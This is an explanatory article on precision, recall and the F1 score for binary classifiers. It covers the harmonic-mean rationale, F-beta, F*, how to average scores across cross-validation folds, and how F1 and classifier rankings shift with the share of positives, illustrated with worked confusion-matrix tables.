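# Precision, recall and the F1 score: how they depend on prevalence and when true negatives can be ignored

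## What do precision, recall and the F1 score measure?

Precision, recall and the F1 score measure how well a binary classifier works. A binary classifier is a procedure that sorts items into two classes, such as a spam filter or a screening test for a disease. Usually one class is of interest, and its members are called positives. Precision is the share of the items labelled positive by the classifier that really are positive. Recall is the share of all positives that the classifier labels positive. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that lies closer to the smaller value.

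F1 comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. In the textbook chapter *Evaluation*, Van Rijsbergen (1979) developed a theory of how to combine precision and recall. F1 has since spread to text analysis, computer vision and the health sciences. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) traced this spread and found that many publications give no reason for using F1, or only that others in the field use it.

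### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Many classifiers do not produce a yes or a no directly. They give each item a score, often an estimate of the probability that the item is positive, and a threshold then turns scores into decisions. Under the rule that Sameni (2026), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, uses, the classifier flags an item as positive if its score is at or above the threshold. (Christen and colleagues require a score strictly above it, which matters only for items that land exactly on the line.)

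If all the items are available at once, one can rank them and flag the top hundred, or the top 5%, instead of using a fixed threshold. As Christen and colleagues point out, whether an item is flagged then depends on the other items' scores, whereas with a fixed threshold a clinic can assess each new patient independently.

Evaluating a classifier requires a test set, a collection of items whose true classes are known. Comparing the classifier's decisions with the true classes gives four possible outcomes, and a table called the confusion matrix counts the items in each. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 items, 1,000 positive and 9,000 negative, and that at the chosen threshold the classifier flags 90% of the positives and 5% of the negatives.

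| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 true positives (TP) | 450 false positives (FP) | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 false negatives (FN) | 8,550 true negatives (TN) | 8,650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The test set fixes the total numbers of actual positives (TP + FN) and actual negatives (FP + TN), so only two of the four counts can vary independently. Once TP and FP are known, FN and TN follow by subtraction. For a given classifier, all four counts change together with the threshold, which Sameni describes as the single degree of freedom left once training is over and the test set is fixed.

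### The measures and their formulas

Threshold metrics are measures computed from these four counts at one threshold. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) maps 22 of them, but the following are enough for most purposes.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example | Does the formula contain TN? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 0.100 | Yes, in the total |
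| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.900 | No |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.667 | No |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.766 | No |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.050 | Yes |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | 0.950 | Yes |
| Youden's J | Recall − false positive rate | 0.850 | Yes, through the false positive rate |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 0.945 | Yes |

Prevalence describes the data and not the classifier: it is the share of positives among all items, and no choice of threshold alters it.

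Recall divides the 900 true positives by the 1,000 positives that exist, while precision divides them by the 1,350 items flagged. *Evaluation in information retrieval* (Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, 2009) expresses both as probabilities for search, where recall is the chance that a relevant document is retrieved and precision is the chance that a retrieved document is relevant. The two are easy to mix up. A medical test with the same numbers would catch nine out of ten patients with the disease, but a patient with a positive result would have only a two-in-three chance of having it.

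The formula for F1 in the table follows from its definition as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall). Since 1/precision is (TP + FP)/TP and 1/recall is (TP + FN)/TP, their sum is (2TP + FP + FN)/TP. Dividing 2 by that sum gives 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which in the example is 1,800 / 2,350, or 0.766.

The false positive rate and specificity concern only the negatives, and they always add up to one. Even a false positive rate of 0.05 produces 450 false alarms among 9,000 negatives, half the number of true positives.

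Youden's J is the rate at which a test flags actual positives minus the rate at which it flags actual negatives. Youden (1950) proposed it in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* as an objective way to rate medical tests that separate the diseased from the healthy imperfectly. J is 1 for a perfect test, 0 for a test that flags both groups at the same rate, as a coin toss would, and −1 for a test that gets every case wrong. Some authors, including Baygin and colleagues, also call it informedness.

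Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the most familiar of these measures but often the least informative. The example classifier has an accuracy of 0.945. A rule that flagged nothing would have zero recall and zero F1, yet its accuracy on the same data would be 0.900 because nine items in ten are negative. With one positive in a hundred, its accuracy would be 0.990, as Baygin and colleagues show.

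The last column of the table matters for what follows. If we add 10,000 very easy negatives to the test set and the classifier correctly leaves them all unflagged, TN rises from 8,550 to 18,550 and nothing else in the confusion matrix changes. Accuracy rises from 0.945 to 0.973, and the false positive rate falls from 0.050 to 0.024, which raises J. Precision, recall and F1 stay the same, a property called true-negative invariance.

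### What happens when the threshold moves

Lowering the threshold can only add items to the flagged group, so the numbers of true positives and false positives never fall. Because the test set contains a fixed number of positives and negatives, recall and the false positive rate never fall either.

Lowering the threshold raises precision when the share of positives among the newly flagged items is higher than the current precision, and reduces it when that share is lower. Suppose a slightly lower threshold flags 60 more items. If 50 of them are positive, the classifier now has 950 true positives among 1,410 flagged items, and precision rises from 0.667 to 0.674. If only 20 are positive, it has 920 true positives, and precision falls to 0.652. Recall rises in both cases, to 0.95 and 0.92 respectively.

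Precision usually falls as the threshold is lowered, at least when negatives are in the majority. A good classifier gives its highest scores mostly to positives, so the items added by lowering the threshold are more often negatives. The decline is rarely smooth. Manning and colleagues explain that as a search engine returns documents one at a time, each irrelevant document lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, while each relevant one raises recall and, unless it is already perfect, precision. A plot of precision against recall therefore has a sawtooth shape.

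At the bottom of the scale, the classifier flags everything, so recall is 1, precision equals prevalence (0.10 in the example) and F1 is 0.182. At the top, it flags nothing, so recall is 0 and precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Christen and colleagues set precision to zero in this case by convention. F1 is still defined when calculated from counts, because the denominator includes the 1,000 missed positives, and it equals 0.

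Recall alone is not very informative, because flagging every item gives a recall of 1. How much precision to give up for more recall depends on the user. Manning and colleagues contrast people browsing the web, who want the first page to contain only relevant results, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who will read through many irrelevant results to avoid missing a relevant document. The F1 of 0.766 is for this classifier at this threshold, and another threshold would generally give a different F1.

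Two curves show all the thresholds at once.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the area under it is the AUROC. The example classifier's chosen threshold corresponds to the point with false positive rate 0.05 and recall 0.90. Youden's J is the height of that point above the diagonal where recall equals the false positive rate.

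The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds, and the area under it is the AUPRC. The example classifier sits at the point on its curve with recall 0.90 and precision 0.667. The curve ends at recall 1 and precision 0.10, where the classifier flags everything.

### The same quantities under other names

Several fields arrived at these measures separately, and each has its own vocabulary. The table draws on Van Rijsbergen for information retrieval and on Valassi's *Binary classifier metrics for optimizing HEP event selection* (2019) for physics. In high-energy physics (HEP), researchers use classifiers to separate the rare particle collisions they want to study (the signal) from the far more numerous others (the background).

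| Term used here | Information retrieval | Medicine | Particle physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, negative | Relevant, irrelevant document | Ill, healthy patient | Signal, background event |
| Flagged | Retrieved | Diagnosed as ill | Selected |
| Recall | Recall | Sensitivity | Signal efficiency |
| Precision | Precision | Positive predictive value | Purity |
| False positive rate | Fallout | 1 − specificity | Background efficiency |
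| Prevalence | Generality | Prevalence | Signal share before selection |

The thesis *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (2019) warns that a lower "background efficiency" is better, because the term means the share of background wrongly accepted as signal. Physicists also report background rejection, which Bielčíková, Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and colleagues (2020) define in *Identifying Heavy-Flavor Jets Using Vectors of Locally Aggregated Descriptors* as one divided by the false positive rate. In the running example it would be 20, because one background event in twenty is accepted as signal. Weather forecasters use a fourth vocabulary, perhaps the clearest. In *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the four outcomes hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections, and they call prevalence the base rate.

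The fields use different metrics as well as different terms. Valassi observes that medicine mainly evaluates tests by recall and the false positive rate, so the evaluation includes the healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Information retrieval and particle physics mainly use recall and precision, neither of which counts correctly rejected items.

A measure can depend on the number of negatives even if its formula leaves out TN. The 10,000 extra negatives above left F1 unchanged only because the classifier rejected all of them. If it had flagged 5% of them, as it did with the original negatives, F1 would have dropped from 0.766 to 0.632. The false positive rate includes TN, but it stays at 0.05 however many negatives are added, provided the classifier flags the same proportion of the new ones.

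F1 therefore raises two questions. The first is how much the score changes with prevalence (the share of positives) when the classifier stays the same, and whether scores from different datasets can then be compared. The second is when it is right to ignore true negatives, as search engineers and physicists do and physicians mostly do not.

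## How does the F1 score combine precision and recall, and what does it hide?

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the reciprocal of the average of 1/precision and 1/recall. 1/precision is the number of items flagged per true positive, and 1/recall is the number of actual positives per true positive.

F1 can also be written in counts as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) describes this as the number of true positives divided by the average of the number of items flagged and the number of actual positives. In the running example, that is 900 / 1,175, or 0.766.

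If precision or recall is very low, its reciprocal is very large and dominates the average. F1 therefore stays close to the smaller value and can never exceed twice that value. Other means are more forgiving:

| Precision | Recall | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.316 | 0.182 |
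| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.505 | 0.100 | 0.020 |

The first two rows are an example from *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* (Chinchor, 1992), which introduced the measure at a competition for programs that extract facts from text. Chinchor wanted a balanced system to score higher than a lopsided one with the same sum of precision and recall, and the harmonic mean has that property.

The F1 score penalises flagging everything only if that makes precision low. Powers describes language-processing systems that always labelled the word "water" a noun. About 90% of its uses are nouns, so this guess has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.947. Using a different mean would not make the score low, since every mean of 0.9 and 1 lies between them.

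### What beta means

F-beta is a weighted version of F1 for users who care more about one of the two quantities. With P for precision and R for recall,

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R) = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN).

Each missed positive counts as much as β² false positives in the denominator. The score equals F1 when β is 1, equals precision when β is 0, and approaches recall as β grows. The example classifier has a higher F2 (0.841) than F0.5 (0.703) because its recall is higher than its precision.

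People usually describe β as the number of times recall is more important than precision. Van Rijsbergen defined it more exactly in *Evaluation*, as the ratio between precision and recall at which the user would trade a small amount of one for an equal amount of the other. The chapter gives this ratio as P/R, but differentiating its formula shows that it should be R/P. With β = 2, the user would make this even trade when recall is twice precision, which happens when the classifier flags twice as many items as there are positives. "Twice as important" is a loose description, because when precision and recall are equal, a small gain in recall raises F2 four times as much as the same gain in precision.

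### Why the harmonic mean?

Van Rijsbergen started from a picture of two overlapping sets, the relevant documents and the retrieved ones. Documents in only one of the sets are errors. Dividing the number of errors by the sum of the two sets' sizes gives a measure of failure, E = (FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN), which equals 1 − F1. Van Rijsbergen did not think the picture alone justified the formula, and went on to derive a general form of E from assumptions about what users want.

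No experiment shows whether a precision of 0.6 with a recall of 0.4 is better than the reverse, in the way that a balance shows which of two objects is heavier. Van Rijsbergen therefore postulated an ordering in which any two pairs of precision and recall values can be compared and the comparisons are transitive. He also assumed that if higher recall is better at one level of precision, it is better at every level, and that the same holds for precision. With some more technical conditions, a theorem from the mathematics of measurement then guarantees that precision and recall can each be put on a scale so that the sum of the two scale values reproduces the ordering. The theorem does not determine the shape of the scales.

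To narrow down the shape, Van Rijsbergen assumed decreasing marginal effectiveness. A user might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but would refuse to make the same trade again. On a plot of precision against recall, the curves that connect equally good combinations then bend towards the origin. Adding the reciprocals 1/P and 1/R produces such curves and leads to the harmonic mean.

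Christen and colleagues reply that other scales do so too. Adding the logarithms of precision and recall leads to the geometric mean, √(PR), whose curves also bend towards the origin. The table shows how much recall must rise to offset a loss of precision under each mean when both start at 0.40.

| Precision | Recall needed to keep F1 at 0.40 | To keep the geometric mean at 0.40 | To keep the arithmetic mean at 0.40 |
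|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

If precision and recall both start at 0.40 and precision falls by 0.10, recall must rise by 0.20 to keep F1 unchanged. If precision falls by another 0.05, recall must rise by another 0.40. The geometric mean also requires larger gains in recall as precision falls, but the increase is less steep. Under the arithmetic mean, equal losses of precision always require equal gains in recall, so Van Rijsbergen's assumption rules it out.

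The reply is correct, and the definition of β does not justify choosing the harmonic mean, because a weighted geometric mean can satisfy it too. The two means can also rank classifiers differently. A classifier with a precision of 0.25 and perfect recall has an F1 of 0.40 and a geometric mean of 0.50, while one with 0.45 for both scores 0.45 on either measure. Van Rijsbergen acknowledges in the chapter that the model does not lead to a unique measure, although later users of F1 often assume he claimed more.

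A newer argument for the harmonic mean is that every F-beta score satisfies a set of axioms for ranking classifiers, while the arithmetic and geometric means of precision and recall do not. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) reports this result, using axioms from *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (2024).

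F1 and the geometric mean of precision and recall behave differently when two classifiers are mixed at random. In a dataset with 100 positives, classifier A flags 100 items and finds 40 positives, while classifier B flags 400 and finds all 100, so both have an F1 of 0.40. If a coin toss decides which classifier to follow for each item, the mixture flags 250 items and finds 70 positives on average, and these counts also give an F1 of 0.40. If B instead flags 625 items to find all 100 positives, A and B both have a geometric mean of 0.40, but their mixture scores only 0.37. It seems odd for a random choice between two equally good classifiers to be worse than both, and this counts in favour of F1.

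None of this gives a reason to prefer β = 1 to other values. Piérard and colleagues looked for the β whose ranking of classifiers lies halfway between the rankings by precision and by recall. They measured the distance between two rankings as the number of swaps of neighbouring classifiers needed to turn one into the other. They examined about 60 programs that separate moving objects from the background in each of 53 videos. The best β ranged from 0.29 to 22.79 and lay between 0.5 and 2 for only 35 videos. When precision and recall disagreed about which of two programs was better, F1 ordered the pair the same way as the halfway ranking 78% of the time on average.

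This shows that F1 is often not a neutral compromise between ranking classifiers by precision and ranking them by recall, but the ranking halfway between the two is not obviously what anyone needs. The β that produces the halfway ranking depends on which classifiers are compared, so adding one could change the order of the others. A user who knows how bad a missed positive is compared with a false alarm has a better basis for choosing β.

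### An older formula and an accidental name

F1 has the same formula as the Dice coefficient, or Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which biologists already used to classify organisms. The Dice coefficient compares two objects by dividing twice the number of characteristics they share by the sum of the numbers each has. F1 treats the set of flagged items and the set of actual positives as the two objects, and their members as the characteristics. Christen and colleagues find the formula better justified in taxonomy, where the characteristics that two organisms both lack are endless and have to be left out. Later sections discuss whether the same reasoning applies to true negatives.

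The letter F seems to come from a mistake. Van Rijsbergen called the measure E, for effectiveness, and used F for the general rule that combines the scales for precision and recall. The organisers of the fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4) in 1992 needed a single number to rank systems, and Chinchor adopted 1 − E under the name "van Rijsbergen's F-measure". Christen and colleagues quote a later recollection, passed on by the researcher David Lewis, that someone had mistaken the function F in van Rijsbergen's book for the definition of the measure. MUC-4 reported the score with β set to 1, 0.5 and 2, but β = 1 became the default almost everywhere.

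### Three classifiers with the same F1

Like any single number, F1 loses information. In an example from Christen and colleagues, three classifiers sort the same 1,000 items, of which 300 are positive.

| Classifier | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 100 | 50 | 0.714 | 0.833 | 0.769 |
| B | 195 | 12 | 105 | 0.942 | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| C | 280 | 148 | 20 | 0.654 | 0.933 | 0.769 |

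If the positives are patients with cancer, few doctors would consider tests B and C equally good. B misses 105 patients and wrongly flags 12 healthy people, while C misses 20 patients and wrongly flags 148 healthy people.

All three classifiers make three errors for every five true positives (150 errors to 250 true positives, 117 to 195, and 168 to 280). F1 depends only on this ratio. It adds false positives and false negatives together, so it doesn't show how many errors are of each kind.

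In the example, C finds 85 more positives than B and raises 136 more false alarms, which is 1.6 false alarms per extra positive found. For a fixed number of positives, F1 stays at 0.769 when false alarms increase at this rate. The general rate that keeps F1 constant is 2/F1 − 1, so it is 3 when F1 is 0.5 and about 1.2 when F1 is 0.9.

Other values of β break the tie. C ranks first on F2 with 0.860, followed by A with 0.806 and B with 0.693, and the order is reversed on F0.5. Christen and colleagues recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F1. They consider relying on F1 alone particularly risky in automated tuning, where software picks the settings with the highest score and nobody looks at the two components.

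### Do the weights depend on the classifier?

A more fundamental objection comes from Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, which concerns programs that decide whether records in different databases refer to the same person. It starts from a rearrangement of the formula. The number of true positives equals recall times the number of actual positives, and also equals precision times the number of flagged items. Substituting each expression for one of the two TPs in the numerator gives

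F1 = (positives × R + flagged × P) / (positives + flagged) = pR + (1 − p)P,

where p = positives / (positives + flagged) = P / (P + R).

F1 is therefore a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall, with weight p on recall. That weight is 0.462 for classifier A, 0.592 for B and 0.412 for C. Hand and Christen argue that the importance of recall should depend on the problem and the user, never on the method being evaluated. Christen and colleagues compare F1 to an elastic ruler because this weight changes with the classifier. Nobody would consider recall twice as important as precision for a neural network but half as important for a different kind of model.

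The algebra is right, but the conclusion wrongly treats p as a measure of importance. Christen and colleagues take p/(1 − p), which is 1.45 for classifier B, as the importance of recall relative to precision. This would be correct if p stayed constant as recall changed, but p depends on recall. Differentiating F1 shows that a small gain in recall is worth (P/R)² times an equal gain in precision, or 2.10 times for B. The terms pR and (1 − p)P are each always half of F1, so the weights are just the values that make the two terms equal.

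Any two classifiers with the same precision and recall get the same F1, whatever method they use, so F1 doesn't apply different standards to different methods. The objection that its weights on precision and recall change between classifiers would also apply to the geometric mean, which can be rewritten as a weighted average with a weight of √P / (√P + √R) on recall. Van Rijsbergen's assumption also requires changing weights. If users become less willing to give up precision as precision falls, the relative value of precision and recall has to depend on how much of each the classifier already has.

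The objection therefore applies only if precision and recall should trade off at a constant rate. Christen and colleagues suggest such a rate by proposing the equally weighted arithmetic mean as a convention. But when one item in ten is positive, that mean gives 0.55 to a classifier that flags everything and only 0.50 to one with precision and recall of 0.50. For most purposes, ranking the first classifier higher is a worse fault than letting the trade-off rate vary.

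Hand and Christen's other remedy is to adjust the thresholds until every method flags the same number of items, which makes p the same for all of them. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes F1 unnecessary, because when the number of flagged items and the number of positives are the same for every method, the method with the most true positives has the highest precision, recall and F1.

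A stronger version of the objection concerns how many false alarms F1 allows for each extra true positive. If the harm from a missed cancer and the harm from a false alarm don't depend on which test a clinic uses, the acceptable number of false alarms per extra cancer found shouldn't either. Under F1, that number is 3 for a test that scores 0.5 and 1.2 for a test that scores 0.9. This is a defect when the harms of errors are known and constant, however the formula is written.

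### F*, a version that is a proportion

Precision and recall are both proportions of something, but an F1 of 0.769 does not mean that 76.9% of any group of items has some property. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) proposed a fix, F* ("F-star"), in a paper named after it:

F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = F1 / (2 − F1).

The denominator counts every item that is positive, flagged or both. F* is the chance that one of these items, picked at random, is a true positive. For the running example, it is 900 / 1,450, or 0.621.

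F* rises whenever F1 rises, so it ranks classifiers in the same order. F* is lower than F1 except when both are 0 or both are 1. An F1 of 0.5 corresponds to an F* of 0.333, and an F1 of 0.9 to an F* of 0.818. F* never exceeds the smaller of precision and recall, so it is not an average of the two.

The formula is old. Taxonomists call it the Jaccard coefficient, and image recognition researchers call it intersection over union. Van Rijsbergen's *Evaluation* lists its complement, 1 − F*, as a special case and credits it to Heine.

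Powers gives a mathematical reason to prefer F*. A proper distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Consider the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y}, where x and y are documents. Measured by 1 − F1, {x} and {y} are each 1/3 away from {x, y} but 1 away from each other, so the detour through {x, y} is only 2/3 long and the inequality fails. Measured by 1 − F*, the distances are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the inequality holds. The inequality matters for tasks such as grouping similar items, but not for choosing the best classifier.

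F* is easier to explain than F1, but it loses the same information. Classifiers A, B and C all have an F* of 0.625.

### Averaging F1 scores

Researchers usually calculate F1 more than once. In cross-validation, they divide the data into parts called folds and test the classifier on each fold after training it on the others. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found three ways of combining the results into a single F1, and noticed that researchers usually don't report which one they used. Their example is a real text classifier tested on about 1,500 documents, only 15 of them positive.

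| Fold | Positives | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The mean of the four F1 scores is 0.69. Calculating F1 from the mean precision and mean recall gives 0.73. Pooling the counts gives 14 true positives, 19 false positives and 1 false negative, for an F1 of 28/48, or 0.58.

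The gap arises because the folds' F1 scores have different denominators. The pooled F1 is an average of the fold scores, weighted by each fold's number of flagged items plus its number of positives. These weights are 6, 9, 21 and 12. The bad third fold, where the classifier flagged 17 documents, has a weight of 21/48 in the pooled score but only 1/4 in the simple average. Accuracy does not have this problem when the folds are equal in size, because its denominator is the number of items.

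To find the best method, Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 was 0.80. Pooling was almost unbiased. The simple average was too low, particularly when positives were rare, because a fold in which the classifier flags nothing scores zero. Leaving out such folds made the result too high. In another of their real examples, with no false positives and one fold in which the classifier flagged nothing, the pooled F1 was 0.77, the simple average 0.67, and the average without that fold 0.89. They warn that the simple average can favour classifiers that produce more false positives, since these are less likely to flag nothing in a fold.

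Powers objects to averaging F1 at all, whether over runs, datasets or classes, because F1 isn't a rate over any real group. Recall is a rate per actual positive and precision is a rate per flagged item, but F1 is relative to a mixture of the two. Christen and colleagues agree, and add that an average of several precisions is at least still a proportion. But a simple average of precision is no safer than one of F1 as an estimate of overall performance, because precision also has a denominator that depends on the classifier. In the table above, the average precision is 0.60, while the precision over all flagged documents is 14/33, or 0.42.

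Pooling is the better choice for folds of one dataset because the folds are samples from the same population, and the aim is to estimate one F1 for that population. Pooling separate datasets, however, lets the largest one dominate the result. Suppose one dataset has 10 positives and another has 1,000, and each method flags as many items as there are positives. Method X has an F1 of 0.9 on the small dataset and 0.5 on the large one, while method Y has 0.5 and 0.7. X has the higher simple average, 0.70 to 0.60, but Y has the higher pooled F1, 0.70 to 0.50.

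The same choice has long existed in information retrieval. *Evaluation* distinguishes micro-evaluation, which pools the documents from all queries, from macro-evaluation, which weights each query equally. The simple average is reasonable for measuring how well a method does on a typical query or dataset, and pooling is reasonable if every item matters equally. When the two results disagree, as they do for X and Y, the individual scores are more informative than either summary.

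## How does the F1 score change with the share of positives?

F1 falls as positives become rarer, even if the classifier treats each class exactly as before. To see how fast, let q be the prevalence, t the recall and f the false positive rate. Among N items there are qN positives, and the classifier flags qtN of them. It also flags (1 − q)fN of the negatives. Precision is the share of positives among all these flagged items:

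precision = qt / (qt + (1 − q)f).

F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of positives:

F1 = 2qt / (qt + q + (1 − q)f).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by q gives a form that is easier to read, and which Sameni derives for F-beta scores in general:

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + kf), where k = (1 − q)/q is the number of negatives per positive.

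Prevalence affects F1 only through kf, the number of false positives per actual positive. The table applies the formulas to the running example, with recall fixed at 0.90 and the false positive rate fixed at 0.05.

| Prevalence | Negatives per positive | False positives per true positive | Precision | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.667 |
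| 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.766 | 0.182 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 5.5 | 0.154 | 0.263 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 55.5 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.002 |

A false positive rate of 5% lowers F1 only slightly when the classes are equal in size. With 999 negatives per positive, the same rate produces about 50 false positives for every actual positive. To reach an F1 of 0.8 at that prevalence with the same recall, the classifier could flag only about one negative in 2,850.

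F1 scores from datasets with different prevalences are therefore not comparable. A classifier with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01 scores 0.646 when 1% of items are positive. A much worse classifier, with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, scores 0.800 on a balanced dataset. Balancing a test set by randomly discarding negatives also raises F1 without improving the classifier. Going from 1% positives to 50% raises the example classifier's score from 0.263 to 0.923.

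Human experts get low scores on rare classes too. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three radiologists with the majority verdict of five others on 500 chest X-rays, treating each of nine possible findings as a separate yes-or-no question. Where the five agreed, the three had an average accuracy of 0.95. Their average F1 was 0.89 for the five findings present in at least a tenth of these X-rays, but 0.71 across all nine. For pneumonia and consolidation, each present in fewer than 1% of them, F1 was below 0.35. Those two scores are rough, since 1% of 500 X-rays is only five, but the formula predicts a drop of this kind. An expert who matches the majority on 90% of positives and 90% of negatives has an expected F1 of 0.90 at a prevalence of 0.5, 0.64 at 0.1 and 0.15 at 0.01.

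### The score for flagging everything

A rule that flags every item has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f of 1, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q), where q is the share of positives. No other rule that ignores information about the items does better, because flagging each item at random with probability p gives an F1 of 2pq/(p + q), which rises with p up to p = 1.

A classifier that labels every example positive has an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced test set and 0.889 on one with 80% positives. An F1 of 0.85 on the second test set is therefore worse than labeling everything positive.

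A classifier that clearly separates the classes can also fall below the baseline. For example, a classifier with a recall of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has an F1 of only 0.645 on balanced data. Comparing the two formulas shows that a classifier beats the baseline only if k(t − f) > 1 − t, meaning that Youden's J times the number of negatives per positive must exceed the share of positives missed. This classifier meets that condition when prevalence is below about 47%.

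When positives are rare, the baseline is close to zero, so a classifier with almost any skill beats it. At a prevalence of 0.001, the example classifier's F1 of 0.035 is 17 times the baseline, while its F1 of 0.923 on balanced data is only 1.4 times the baseline. Dividing F1 by the baseline therefore does not remove the effect of prevalence, and in this case reverses its direction.

### Prevalence can change which classifier ranks first

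The ranking of classifiers by F1 can change with the share of positives, because F1 does not fall by the same proportion for every classifier. Suppose classifier A has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10, while classifier B, which labels fewer items positive, has a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.01. The table shows how each would classify 10,000 items.

| Prevalence | A: true / false positives | B: true / false positives | F1 of A | F1 of B |
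|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,750 / 500 | 3,500 / 50 | 0.927 | 0.819 |
| 0.1 | 950 / 900 | 700 / 90 | 0.667 | 0.782 |
| 0.01 | 95 / 990 | 70 / 99 | 0.160 | 0.520 |

A's F1 score is much higher than the other classifier's on balanced data, but much lower when 1% of items are positive. Both score 0.804 at a prevalence of about 19.5%.

The reversal reflects a real change in the tradeoff between A and B. On balanced data, switching from B to A finds 1,250 more positives and raises 450 more false alarms, or 0.36 for each extra positive. At a prevalence of 0.01, the same switch finds 25 more positives and raises 891 more false alarms, or about 36 for each extra positive. Anyone who minds false alarms at all will prefer B once positives are rare enough.

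Suppose a missed positive is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. A is then the better choice while prevalence is above about 1.8%, because it adds fewer than 20 false alarms for each extra positive it finds. But B already has the higher F1 score once prevalence falls to 19%, so between these two prevalences a user who chose by F1 would pick the more harmful classifier.

### What F1 becomes at the extremes

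The formula also shows what F1 rewards when one class is very rare.

As q approaches 0, the number of negatives per positive, k, grows without limit. Unless f is exactly zero, kf becomes much larger than 1 + t, so F1 is close to 2t/(kf) and precision, t/(t + kf), is close to t/(kf). F1 therefore approaches twice the precision as both approach zero. In the first table, F1 is 1.71 times the precision at a prevalence of 0.01 and 1.96 times at 0.001.

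Ranking by F1 then amounts to ranking by t/f, and recall affects the ranking almost only through that ratio. When one item in a thousand is positive, a classifier that finds one positive in ten, with t = 0.10 and f = 0.001, has an F1 of 0.095, while the example classifier, which finds nine in ten, has an F1 of 0.035.

As q approaches 1, kf approaches 0 and F1 approaches 2t/(1 + t), which depends on recall alone. For the example classifier, this limit is 0.947. Since false alarms no longer affect the score, flagging everything gets the best possible F1.

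The same change is visible on an ROC plot. Piérard and colleagues show that all classifiers with the same F1 lie on a straight line, and that the lines for different F1 values all meet where recall is 0 and the false positive rate is −1/k. No classifier can have a negative false positive rate, but the position of this point determines how F1 ranks classifiers. Lines of equal precision meet at the origin, and lines of equal recall are horizontal. When positives are rare, −1/k is close to 0, so the F1 lines almost coincide with the precision lines. When positives are very common, the meeting point is far to the left, so the F1 lines are almost horizontal, like the recall lines.

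So F1 ranks classifiers more like precision does in some datasets and more like recall does in others. Piérard and colleagues calculated the prevalence at which its ranking is halfway between the two. They assumed that the classifiers all face the same prevalence and are spread evenly over the half of the ROC plot above the diagonal, where recall exceeds the false positive rate. F1 then gives the halfway ranking from the previous section only when the prevalence is about 0.325. If the classifiers are spread evenly over the whole plot, that prevalence is 0.381.

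By the paper's formulas, precision and recall rank about half of all pairs of these imagined classifiers in opposite orders. F1 gives the same ranking as precision for 97% of those pairs at a prevalence of 0.01, 80% at 0.1 and only 33% at 0.5. This agrees with the two limits above. One sentence in the paper wrongly describes the agreement between F1 and precision as rising from 0 to 1 as prevalence increases. Under the paper's own equations it falls from 1 to 0, and the general discussion of the limits is also correct. The 0.325 result does not depend on the mistaken sentence.

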